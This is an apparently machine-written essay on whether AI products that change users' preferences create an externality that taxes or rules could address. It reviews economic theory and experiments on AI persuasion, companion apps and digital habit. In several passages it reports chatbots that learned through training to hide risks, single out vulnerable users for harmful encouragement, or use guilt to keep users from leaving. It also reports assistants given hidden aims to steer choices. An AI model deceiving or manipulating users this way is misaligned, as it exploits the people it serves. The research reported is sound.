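# Preference change as an externality of AI products: can it be priced or regulated?

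## What do economists mean by preference change and externality?

Economists use "preference change" to mean a change in how a person ranks options about which they are fully informed. An externality is a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on someone outside it and that the price does not reflect, such as factory smoke. Some writers on artificial intelligence have combined the two ideas. Recommender systems (software that picks the next video, song or product for each user), chatbots and companion apps may change what their users want, and the prices of these products do not reflect that change. If the change does harm, and the harm is similar enough to pollution, the remedies governments use against pollution might also work here.

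Suppose a company markets a chatbot as a friend or partner and trains it to lengthen sessions. The chatbot tries different replies, the company records how long people keep talking after each one, and training makes the replies that keep people talking more likely. Nobody at the company needs to intend anything more than longer sessions. A year later, one user spends most evenings with the chatbot and says she prefers it to seeing her friends.

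She now spends more hours on the app and fewer with friends, but this change in behaviour could have several causes. Her circumstances may have changed, if her friends moved away or the app became free. Her beliefs may have changed, if she now wrongly thinks her friends find her tiresome, in which case she would go back to them once the mistake was corrected. Or she may have a habit of opening the app at nine each evening without deciding to, which a fortnight with a broken phone might end. Her tastes have changed only if she would still rank the app above her friends when she knew the facts about both, had broken the routine, and had her friends as near and as willing as before. Economists call this ranking a "taste" or "preference". The maker's logs record only behaviour, which is one reason it is hard to find out how often AI products change tastes and by how much.

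### Externalities, internalities and corrective taxes

The idea of an externality goes back to the British economist Arthur Pigou. In *The Economics of Welfare*, he described a person who, while performing a paid service for a customer, incidentally helps or hurts other people, when nobody can collect payment for the help or enforce compensation for the hurt. He cited a 1918 inquiry in Manchester that compared household washing bills there with those in Harrogate, a town with cleaner air. Manchester's working-class households each spent 7½ pence a week more on fuel and washing materials, which came to over £290,000 a year for the city. The factories' customers paid none of this, so these costs gave the factories no reason to burn less coal.

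A corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax, makes people take into account the harm their activity does to others. It equals the uncounted harm from one more unit of the activity. If burning another ton of coal does £1 of damage to other people's washing, the tax is £1 a ton, and the factory burns the coal only when the benefit covers both the fuel bill and the damage. Pigou's examples include the special taxes on alcohol, whose sale leads to extra spending on police and prisons, and the British petrol duty, which paid for the roads that cars wore out.

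An internality is like an externality, except that the overlooked harm falls on the chooser's own later self, as when someone scrolls until two in the morning and works badly the next day. Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) made early use of the word in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, where volunteers worked for money in six experimental procedures. Every choice earned a guaranteed payment, but its size or speed depended on the volunteer's own recent choices, so volunteers could make their later payments smaller or slower. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2023), in *Sin Taxes*, trace internalities to such causes as limited attention, overconfidence and lapses of self-control, and treat them as a second reason for corrective taxes, alongside externalities. *Should We Tax Sugar-Sweetened Beverages?*, a review of the theory and evidence, applies both reasons to sugary drinks.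 It counts the health system's costs from drinkers' illnesses as an externality, and the harm drinkers do to themselves through poor nutrition knowledge or weak self-control as an internality.

In the companion case, the friends who lose time with the user bear an external cost. If she ends up lonely and did not foresee it, her loneliness is an internality. A changed taste fits neither definition well, because her later self, who is supposed to bear the cost, may be content with her new preferences. She is also the app's customer, so it is debatable whether a harm to her is external at all.

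Even when a harm plainly falls on outsiders, a tax may be unnecessary if the two sides can bargain. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) gives the example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farm. A third steer would destroy three more tons of a crop that sells for $1 a ton. If the law makes the rancher liable, the third steer costs him an extra $3 in damages. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 not to keep the steer, and he gives up that money if he keeps it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth $3 more than his other costs. The law therefore affects who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

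That result requires bargaining to cost nothing, an assumption Coase called very unrealistic. People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. When smoke settles on a whole city, these costs may exceed any gain from a bargain. The companion user's friends would find bargaining harder than the farmer would. They would have to trace her absence to the way a company trains its software, find the many other people in their position, and agree with the company on how the software should talk, which would be hard to describe in a contract. Coase did not conclude that the state should therefore step in, because regulation has its own costs. Sometimes these are larger than the harm, and then it is best to leave the harm alone.

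### Why economists took tastes as given

Both the tax and the bargain require someone to put a value on the harm, and economists value things by what people want. The usual measure is consumer surplus, which is the most that buyers were willing to pay minus what they did pay, added up over all buyers. Total surplus also includes the firm's profit, after subtracting what it spends on persuasion.

A hypothetical example shows what goes wrong when preferences change. Suppose the companion app costs $12 a month and the user would at first pay up to $30 for it, so her surplus is $18. The maker then spends $5 a month making her fonder of the app, and she becomes willing to pay $50 for the same conversations. Serving her costs the maker another $2 a month, so its monthly profit is $5.

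| | Valued by her old tastes | Valued by her new tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Her surplus | $18 | $38 |
| The maker's profit | $5 | $5 |
| Total surplus | $23 | $43 |

Ex-ante welfare is measured by the preferences the consumer had before the product influenced her, and ex-post welfare by the preferences she has afterwards. Total surplus was $28 before the $5 was spent on persuasion. The persuasion wasted $5 by the ex-ante measure but produced a gain of $15 by the ex-post measure, and no fact about prices or costs determines which measure is right.

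The difficulty arises only when tastes change. Pigou remarked that his account had tacitly assumed that the general conditions of popular taste stay the same, and he made little progress when he relaxed the assumption. He thought that some advertising develops new wants whose satisfaction adds to social well-being, and mentioned the Greek government's campaign to promote currants. But he allowed that a taste for currants probably grows partly at the expense of a taste for something else. He proposed a tax on advertising that merely moves customers from one seller to another.

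*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) proposes that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain every change in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes. It assumes that people want things they produce for themselves from market goods, time and skill, rather than the goods themselves. Music appreciation is one example. Someone who listens to a lot of music builds up "consumption capital", so each hour of listening yields more appreciation. This lowers the effective price of appreciation, and the listener consumes more of it even though their taste for it has not changed.

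They handle advertising the same way. A household gets an amount Z of what it ultimately wants (prestige, say) from a quantity x of a product, according to

Z = g(A) · x

where g(A) rises with the amount of advertising, A. If the product's price is p, a unit of Z costs the household p / g(A). Advertising that doubles g halves that cost, and the household may buy more. It does so because it believes, "correctly or incorrectly", that the product now delivers more. What looked like a new taste has become a new belief.

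The companion user fits this scheme easily. She has become good at drawing comfort from the app, so that comfort now takes her less effort, which economists treat as a fall in its price, while her skill at friendship may have declined. Stigler and Becker hold that a heroin user who accurately foresees the consequences is better off than he would be if someone stopped him. The same reasoning would give no grounds for restricting the app unless she has false beliefs or her use of it hurts third parties. But they also concede that their thesis cannot be proved directly. They recommend it because it yields useful predictions, and they dismiss talk of changing tastes as ad hoc arguments that conceal failures of analysis. That gives an economist a reason to look for a price effect first. It gives a regulator much less, because a theorist who is free to choose what people "ultimately" want can describe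 almost any change of taste as a change in skill.

### The case for endogenous preferences

Preferences are endogenous when they depend on the products, prices and institutions a person encounters. In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles (1998) gathered the evidence that markets shape tastes and values in this way. He granted that the older assumption of fixed preferences has merits, since it gives economists a common framework and reflects both a healthy dislike of social engineering and how little anyone knows about where preferences come from. But he considered it unrealistic. If a policy affects preferences, an economist who ignores this can neither predict the policy's results accurately nor evaluate them coherently.

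Bowles also gave a test for distinguishing a change in preferences from a change in behaviour. If an institution alters what people do only by altering their incentives, the effect should stop when the incentives do, whereas a changed preference stays with the person in new situations. He described an experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer that fits this test. Groups of five played a game in which each member could contribute to a common pot. Some groups played the standard version, in which each player gained most by giving nothing, and others played a modified version, in which each player gained most by giving the maximum. After eight rounds, every group played the standard version for seven more. Among groups whose members had been free to talk to one another, those that had started with the modified version now gave significantly less than those that had played the standard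 version throughout, and their questionnaires showed less concern with fairness. Seven rounds are thin evidence of a lasting change, and Bowles conceded that few of the effects he surveyed rest on evidence that would convince a confirmed sceptic. He also defined preferences broadly, to include habits and addictions. Formal models have since become available too. *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences*, for instance, presents one in which people's attitudes to risk depend on the market risks they have met.

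A short argument near the end of Bowles's article links this literature to externalities. People's preferences affect others in ways that no contract covers. A taste for smoking harms bystanders, for example, and a norm of generosity benefits strangers. So how people acquire their preferences is a public concern, and a market that instils bad ones exhibits "a kind of market failure". This is an ordinary externality, which falls on third parties through what the person with the new taste does. Bowles did not claim that a new taste in itself harms the person who has it, and he noted that a welfare economics along his lines would have to face the old liberal reluctance to rank some people's ends above others'.

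### How the two ideas met in AI

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) go further in their claim about AI in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, writing that "an externality of behavior change is preference change." They start from the psychology of choice, in which people do what they like and also come to like what they have done. For example, a recommender system designed to change a listener's behaviour also changes their preferences as a side effect. It steers the listener towards certain songs, and the listener grows fond of them. The system then treats the resulting clicks as evidence of what the listener wanted all along and recommends more of the same.

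"Externality" in that sentence means roughly an unintended side effect. The word appears in the abstract, but the article offers no model of welfare and no estimate of a cost that a tax could match. Franklin and colleagues also define preference broadly, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about liking or disliking, so some of what they call preference change is what economists, using stricter terms, would call habit. Their distinction between permissible preference change and manipulation bears more directly on regulation. Many preference changes are welcome, as when people take courses to learn to enjoy opera. To separate these from manipulation, the article uses meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how one's preferences may be changed. For example, a user might download a companion app hoping to become more at ease alone, a meta-preference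 the app may satisfy. But if the app shapes every reply to lengthen sessions, it violates the meta-preferences of any user who would be dismayed to learn this.

Manipulation, broadly, is influence that bypasses or exploits weaknesses in a person's judgement. Definitions vary, and Franklin and colleagues draw on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who considers influence manipulative if it fails to engage people's capacity for reflective choice. Regulators often prefer terms that describe the product rather than the user's mind. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into decisions they would not otherwise make, such as a cancel button that takes six screens to find. Addictive design means features intended, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as an endless feed. Both terms concern behaviour, and a firm can use dark patterns or addictive design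 without changing anyone's tastes.

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, points out that an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped create, so people's choices are no longer always independent evidence of what is good for them.

### Who pays for the products

The products at issue are recommender systems, general chatbots, companion apps and assistants that carry advertising. They make money in different ways, so their makers profit from different changes in users' preferences.

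Advertisers fund most free feeds, so revenue from these feeds grows with the time users spend on them and with the advertisers' success in selling to those users. According to Franklin and colleagues, commercial recommenders aim at clicks, purchases and time on the platform. The firm therefore gains when users develop a stronger taste for the feed or for the advertised goods. A government can tax advertising revenue or hours of use, since a firm can count both, but neither measures changed tastes.

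A subscription creates different incentives. The companion app that charges $12 a month earns nothing from an extra hour of conversation and has to pay for the computing. Its revenue depends on renewals, so long sessions matter only to the extent that they predict renewal, and an attachment that makes cancelling painful is worth more to the firm than the hours. A tax on advertising would not affect this firm, but rules on cancellation, or liability for harm to users, would.

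An assistant that books hotels or recommends shoes may earn its owner a commission, which is a share of each sale it brings about. The owner can profit from even a short conversation if it leaves the user wanting a more expensive hotel, so limiting the time users spend with the assistant would do little to prevent this influence. A disclosure rule could be more specific, because the assistant can state who pays the commission and how much it is. Many firms mix business models by offering a free version with advertisements and a paid version without them, which gives them different reasons to influence different users of the same chatbot.

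## Do AI products change what people want?

Randomised experiments show that AI can change people's opinions and choices, at least for a while, and that phone apps are habit-forming. The evidence that AI products change tastes is much weaker, mainly because most researchers set out to measure something else.

### What would show a lasting change of taste?

To learn whether a companion app makes its users prefer it to their friends, researchers need to randomly assign some people to the app and others to a plainer chatbot or nothing. Otherwise they can't tell whether the app changed people or attracted people whose lives were already changing. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. But the users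 chose how much to use the service, and some may have turned to it because their social lives were getting worse.

Researchers also have to take the app away and measure what people want months later. Habits and the effects of a recent conversation fade without use of the app, but a lasting change of taste should remain.

Finally, they have to offer both groups a choice between the app and its alternatives, on equal terms and with full information. The choice should be real, such as how to spend an evening, because users give up nothing in a hypothetical one. If the two groups choose alike once they know the facts, the app changed beliefs rather than tastes. In four experiments on belief change, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot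 instructed to argue for or against it. The chatbots could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the rise.

### Opinions

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions about public policy. A person's opinion on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, depends on both what they believe the payment would do and what they value, and a rating of agreement doesn't separate the two.

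*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for hours, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

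The advantage seems to have come from the amount of information. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a system to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters they had coached. That suggests people were mostly acquiring beliefs. Those beliefs may not always have been true, because the number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did.

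Most of the effect wore off. Among the 2,782 people who rated the proposals again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

These people had agreed to discuss a policy with someone who might try to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever it had an opportunity. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some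 of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

The researchers then treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. Eight weeks of covert persuasion had moved the vote by about 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. The 1 point could easily be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7. On a finer index of three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely detectable, and the effect of the open conversation was 0.36. (A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the average.)

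One reason for the gap is that 40% of the covert group never encountered the message, because the chatbot raised the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations. But the message moved the people it did reach by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, so a passing remark also seems to persuade much less than a sustained argument. Even these remarks hurt the provider, because the covert group found the chatbot more biased and was less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues measured the 21-point effect immediately after the conversation, and the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that most of such an effect would fade.

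In a smaller test during the four weeks of familiarisation, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either praised it or gave a balanced account. Praise improved attitudes to social media by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. So a chatbot can improve people's opinion of another product for some weeks, though people who think better of social media may not want more of it.

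### Choices

In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, 2,547 people talked with an AI system or a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Another 341 people had the same option after an unrelated chat. The fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI system by about 21 pence. When people faced a new donation decision about four and a half months later, the researchers could detect no remaining effect from either the fundraisers or the AI system.

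Shopping and personal advice are closer to what commercial assistants do. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people were given hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had four options, one that the researchers considered best and three that they considered harmful. People rated the options before and after talking to an assistant. One group had a neutral assistant, a second had an assistant with a hidden aim of steering them to a harmful option, and a third had an assistant with the same aim and a set of established psychological tactics.

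In the emotional scenarios, people moved to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative assistant, compared with 12.8% with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, they did so in about 60% of cases with the manipulative assistants, compared with either 28.3% or 35.8% with the neutral one (the paper's results section and abstract give different figures). The tactics added little, so an assistant with a hidden commercial aim may not need them. Most people also rated the manipulative assistants as helpful.

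Sabour and colleagues describe the new ratings as preference shifts, but people's preferences, in the economists' sense, may not have changed. The assistants could divert attention, invent information and leave out drawbacks, so someone with unchanged tastes might well pick a worse product. The researchers took the ratings right after the conversation and told participants the truth only at the end of the study. If they had then asked participants to choose again, they could have seen how much of the shift came from misinformation.

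### Habit and dependence

The benchmark study of digital habits predates today's chatbots. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recorded how much time about 2,000 American adults spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, they paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour participants cut from their use. Participants in this group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the others, a 39% reduction. The gap was 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that.

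Two-thirds of the reduction therefore disappeared soon after the incentive ended, as one would expect if most of it was a response to the money. The rest seems to have persisted because the break had weakened a habit. This remaining reduction was still shrinking in the sixth week, so testing for a change in taste would require a longer wait.

The researchers also gave a randomly chosen group a tool for setting their own daily limits, and the group cut their use by 22 minutes a day without being paid. In the researchers' model, self-control problems account for 31% of all use, partly because each lapse strengthens the habit. This is good evidence of an internality, which can occur even if no one's tastes have changed.

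Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on chatbots in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen, and blocked the assistants' websites in their browsers. Most used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Even so, the people who stopped for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than those who stopped for one day, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for the help they usually got from AI. Two weeks after regaining access, the two-week group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely.

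The results on habit are less clear. At that follow-up, the two-week group reported spending less time on AI than the one-day group, but there was no significant difference in the ChatGPT records of those who shared them. The social effects don't imply a change of taste either. Someone who can't ask a chatbot for a recipe may call her mother and enjoy the conversation without her tastes having changed.

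*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment on dependence with the most detailed measures. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal workings to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. On a 100-point scale, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at the first session, but only 4 points more engaging at the twentieth. Yet over the month, people with the warm versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and by the end of the study they were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The warm versions did not detectably improve their emotional or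 social health.

Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", a pattern psychologists know from addiction. They classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one would put one more person in that class. Moderately warm models had the strongest effects, and they found that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level of warmth.

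A growing wish for AI companionship might reflect a change of taste or a change of belief. People with the warm versions also came to believe more strongly that AI is conscious, and some may have wanted its company for that reason. The researchers took their last measurements when the month of daily conversations ended, so nobody knows how long the wish lasted. They found no effect in a separate group measured a month after a single conversation.

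Two other trials found little effect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming. In the other, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), neither the chatbot's voice nor the assigned type of conversation significantly affected emotional dependence. People who used the chatbot for longer were more dependent and lonelier, but they had chosen how long to use it, so the longer use may not have been the cause.

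### The experiments closest to taste

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, came closer to measuring a taste by asking people where they would rather go for personal advice. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either used no AI or discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that was sycophantic (it readily affirmed whatever they thought), neutral or challenging. People usually preferred to ask friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) among those who used the sycophantic chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, though they spent no less time with others.

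Part of this shift may be a change in beliefs rather than preferences. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand them would take more effort. If they were wrong, a good conversation with that person might restore the old ranking. The researchers also asked their questions during and at the end of the three weeks, while the chatbot was still fresh in people's minds.

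In another of their experiments, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They had only just tried it, so they probably liked affirmation already. A product that offers more affirmation may therefore become popular without changing anyone's tastes. *Tailored to you* (2026) compared personalised and ordinary language models with 992 people and also found differences in how people sought advice and shared information, but over only five days.

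All the experiments in the table below had randomised comparison groups. None of them passes the whole test.

| Experiment | What it measured | Latest check after the treatment ended | Choice with full information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions and donations | 5–10 months for opinions, about 4.5 months for donations | No |
| Velez and colleagues | Opinions | Three weeks, for social media only | No |
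| Sabour and colleagues | Hypothetical choices | None | No |
| Allcott and colleagues | Time on phone apps | Six weeks | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Loneliness, social contact, AI use | Two weeks | No |
| Kirk and colleagues | Liking, attachment, intentions | One month, after a single conversation only | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Preferred source of advice | None | No |

Some of these experiments found no effect, but that doesn't mean AI products leave tastes alone. How informative each null result is depends on the experiment's precision. Kirk and colleagues put the effect of warm models on social health between −0.02 and 0.10 standard deviations, which makes a large effect over four weeks unlikely. The trial with 183 people was too small to rule out an effect as large as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found.

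These researchers left other questions unstudied. Nobody took an AI companion away from people who had used it daily for a year, waited several months and then offered them an informed choice. For recommender systems, Allcott and colleagues measured time spent on YouTube and Instagram, which can't show whether the feeds changed what people like to watch. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not appeared in the real world. This is a reason to doubt dramatic claims, but weaker evidence than a field experiment, because small changes across millions of people would be hard to notice without a control group.

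### How training can reward changing the user

In most of these experiments, researchers gave a chatbot instructions or adjusted it by hand. A commercial system can instead learn from its users' reactions, which may reward it for changing the users.

Imagine a video app that shows ten videos per session. One user clicks on five of them when she gets a varied mix, and on four when she gets only celebrity gossip. But after ten sessions of gossip she has grown fond of it, and from then on she clicks on eight. Over 100 sessions the mix earns 500 clicks, while gossip earns

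10 × 4 + 90 × 8 = 760

Training favours the mix if the score depends only on the next session, and gossip if it depends on the total, even though gossip gets ten fewer clicks in the early sessions. Gossip gets more clicks overall because it makes the user easier to please. The score would be the same if she had merely formed a habit, or had come to believe that everyone at work talks about celebrities, so the training rewards anything that raises later clicks, not specifically a change of taste.

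*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) was an early attempt to deal with this. It proposed a way to predict how a recommender would shift its users' preferences before deployment, and to penalize unwanted shifts during training. In simulations, the penalty kept users' preferences significantly closer to what the paper defined as safe. The method needs a model of how preferences produce choices, but the paper acknowledges that there is no ground truth for human preferences to check such a model against. A developer can test whether the model predicts behaviour, but it would still be hard to tell a taste from a habit.

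Language models raise the same problem when developers train them on users' ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. In one setting, the user is considering something harmful, such as trying smoking. The simulation assumes that a user who goes ahead enjoys it and then rates the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers, and many more users went ahead. As with the gossip, the training rewarded the chatbot for producing a user who would be easier to satisfy.

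The researchers admit that this setting is unrealistic. They are more confident in their finding that the harm can concentrate on a few people. In simulated therapy conversations, even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise these users and encourage them while behaving properly with almost everyone else. An average over all users could easily miss this. The users were software, so the experiment shows what training can reward but not how much real people's tastes would change.

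Much chatbot training optimizes over a shorter period than the gossip example does. A rater compares two replies, and training makes replies like the preferred one more likely. *Position* (2026), which argues for language models that serve users' well-being, objects that such ratings reward whatever feels supportive in the moment, which is often agreement. Kirk and colleagues' results support this objection, because first-session ratings would have greatly overstated how engaging people found the warm models a month later. Such training doesn't reward a model for giving up approval now to make the user more compliant later, though it can still change people by accident.

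A company can still select for effects over a longer period without changing the ratings. If it tests two versions of a companion app and keeps the one with more subscribers after six months, it selects for whatever makes people stay. Some companion apps already use crude methods to keep people talking. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises an audit which found that five of six major apps responded to users' goodbyes with tactics such as guilt, and that these tactics significantly increased engagement. It is unclear from the summary whether the tactics came from designers or from training.

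*Long-term Measurements* (2026) recommends that developers collect data on users over long periods and use it in training, because current methods don't account for how preferences may deteriorate. Whether this helps depends on what developers measure. A companion app whose users can't bear to cancel would score well on renewals but badly on how those users are doing a year later. To measure the latter, the company would have to keep asking users who had left and no longer paid it anything.

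## Is the harm external to the transaction?

A change in the user's own tastes is not an externality in the textbook sense. The economist George Stigler defined an externality as an effect "upon a person who was not a party to the decision". *What, Exactly, Are Negative Externalities?*, an explainer from the American Institute for Economic Research, quotes this definition and says that almost any economics textbook has a similar one. Someone who subscribes to a companion app is a party to the decision because they are the firm's customer.

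Economists don't count harm to customers as an externality because a customer who foresees a harm can subtract it from what she is willing to pay. Suppose the $12-a-month companion app would be worth $30 a month to her if it had no effect on her friendships. If she expects it to do $25 of damage to them each month, it is worth only $5 to her and she doesn't subscribe. The firm loses her $12, which gives it a reason to build an app that does less damage to friendships. This works only if she bears the harm herself, foresees it and weighs it fully.

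Looser definitions of an externality would include harm to the subscriber herself. *Theory of externalities* (Cornes and Sandler, 1996) starts from James Meade's definition, which covers damage to people who were not "fully consenting parties" to the decision that caused it. A subscriber who agreed to pay $12, but not to a change in her tastes, arguably qualifies. Cornes and Sandler warn that this definition is extremely broad. It might also cover a diner who regrets ordering a dessert her waiter recommended.

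*On the definition of externality as a missing market* (Berta, 2017) traces the history of Kenneth Arrow's definition, which covers any unpriced effect of one agent's activity on another's welfare. A change of taste could count, since nobody buys or sells such changes separately. But Berta shows that the definition can take in nearly every unpriced dealing between people, so some economists have tried to limit the term to unintended side effects. That limit would be odd here, because a firm that made users fonder of its app would cause an externality only if it did so by accident.

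### Costs to the user's later self

Suppose the user cancels plans with friends to spend the evening with the companion, meaning to do it only once, but then does the same most weeks. After a year, her friends have stopped inviting her. She could have foreseen this but gave it too little weight. Her loss is an internality, which some economists would tax like an externality.

Whitman (2006), in *Against the New Paternalism*, objects that economists who write about internalities have borrowed Pigou's argument and ignored Coase's reply to it. Coase pointed out that preventing harm to one party harms the other, as when protecting a farmer's crop harms the rancher. Similarly, keeping the user off the app for the sake of next year's friendships deprives her of comfort tonight, and the conflict alone does not show which loss is larger. Whitman gives the example of people who would rather have $110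 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. A policy could make them consistent by getting them either always to wait or never to wait. Whitman also argues that people can bargain with themselves, for instance by making an agreement with a workout partner.

Such bargains are not always possible. Rasmusen (2012) models one person as three selves at different times. The selves cannot borrow against future income, so the later ones cannot pay the earlier one to give up a vice. If someone else suppressed the vice and arranged the payment, every self would be better off. Even without the payment, the gains would exceed the losses.

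Whitman's main example is a snack cake, which stays the same when its buyer goes on a diet. But a company can train a companion app on the conversations in which users try to leave, so that the app gets better at retaining them, which makes it harder for them to stick to their resolutions.

A changed taste is an internality only if the user comes to regret it, perhaps because she wishes she still looked forward to seeing people. Defenders of internality taxes promise to help people by those people's own standards, but if a user is content with her new taste, it is unclear whether to apply her standards from before the change or after it.

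### Costs to other people

Some harms are external by any definition. If a father comes to prefer a chatbot's company in the evening, his children lose time with him, though they never agreed to anything. The harm can spread further through norms. Once enough people in a town would rather stay in with an app, those who still want to go out have fewer friends to go with.

AI products can also harm outsiders through politics. *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* (Acemoglu and Johnson) argues that platforms funded by advertising hold people's attention by promoting emotionally charged material, including hate speech. It cites research which found that Donald Trump's anti-Muslim tweets led to more hate crimes against Muslims. Victims of these crimes may never have used Twitter. This is evidence of an external harm, but not of changed tastes, because the tweets may have altered beliefs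 or emboldened people who were already hostile. The research also concerns one politician's posts more than the software that recommended them.

Economists have put a dollar figure on another external harm, the fear of missing out. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students how much they would need to be paid, or would pay, to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Their final samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. The students chose between keeping the account and a series of payments, which revealed the least they would accept. A computer would then make an offer to a randomly selected student, who would receive the full offer if it exceeded that minimum. The students had a financial reason to answer honestly, because exaggerating the minimum could not raise the payment and might lose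 them a good deal.

The researchers asked about three situations, shown in order in the table below. In the first, the student stops alone. In the second, the researchers have also offered the other participating students at the university money to stop. In the third, one decision deactivates every participating student's account, including the student's own.

| Situation | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
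|---|---|---|
| The student stops and others carry on | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student stops after others have had an offer to stop | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Everyone taking part stops | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average user wanted money to leave on their own but would have paid for everyone to leave together. Among TikTok users, 60% would have paid something for this, as would 46% of Instagram users. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do, though they would prefer that it did not exist.

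The usual measure of consumer surplus misses the trap because it compares using the app with being the one person who doesn't. Let u(1, X) be a student's well-being when she uses the app along with a share X of other people, u(0, X) her well-being when they use it and she does not, and p its price. Well-being is zero if nobody uses it. Then

value of using the app = u(1, X) − p − u(0, X)

value of the app's existence = u(1, X) − p

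A user is trapped if she values using the app positively but its existence negatively, which can happen only if u(0, X), her utility from staying off the app while others use it, is below zero. TikTok and Instagram are free to use, so the two average values for TikTok are $55 and −$24. If a campus-wide deactivation approximates a world without the app, being left out costs the average user about $79 over four weeks for TikTok and $53 for Instagram.

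People who did not use the apps gave more direct evidence of harm to outsiders. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the experiment, reports that 83% of TikTok non-users would pay for their campus to stop using it. The share for Instagram was 56%, but that sample had only 25 non-users. Students valued the existence of maps apps highly, which suggests that they did not simply dislike technology companies. Among users who would have preferred a world without the platform, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out.

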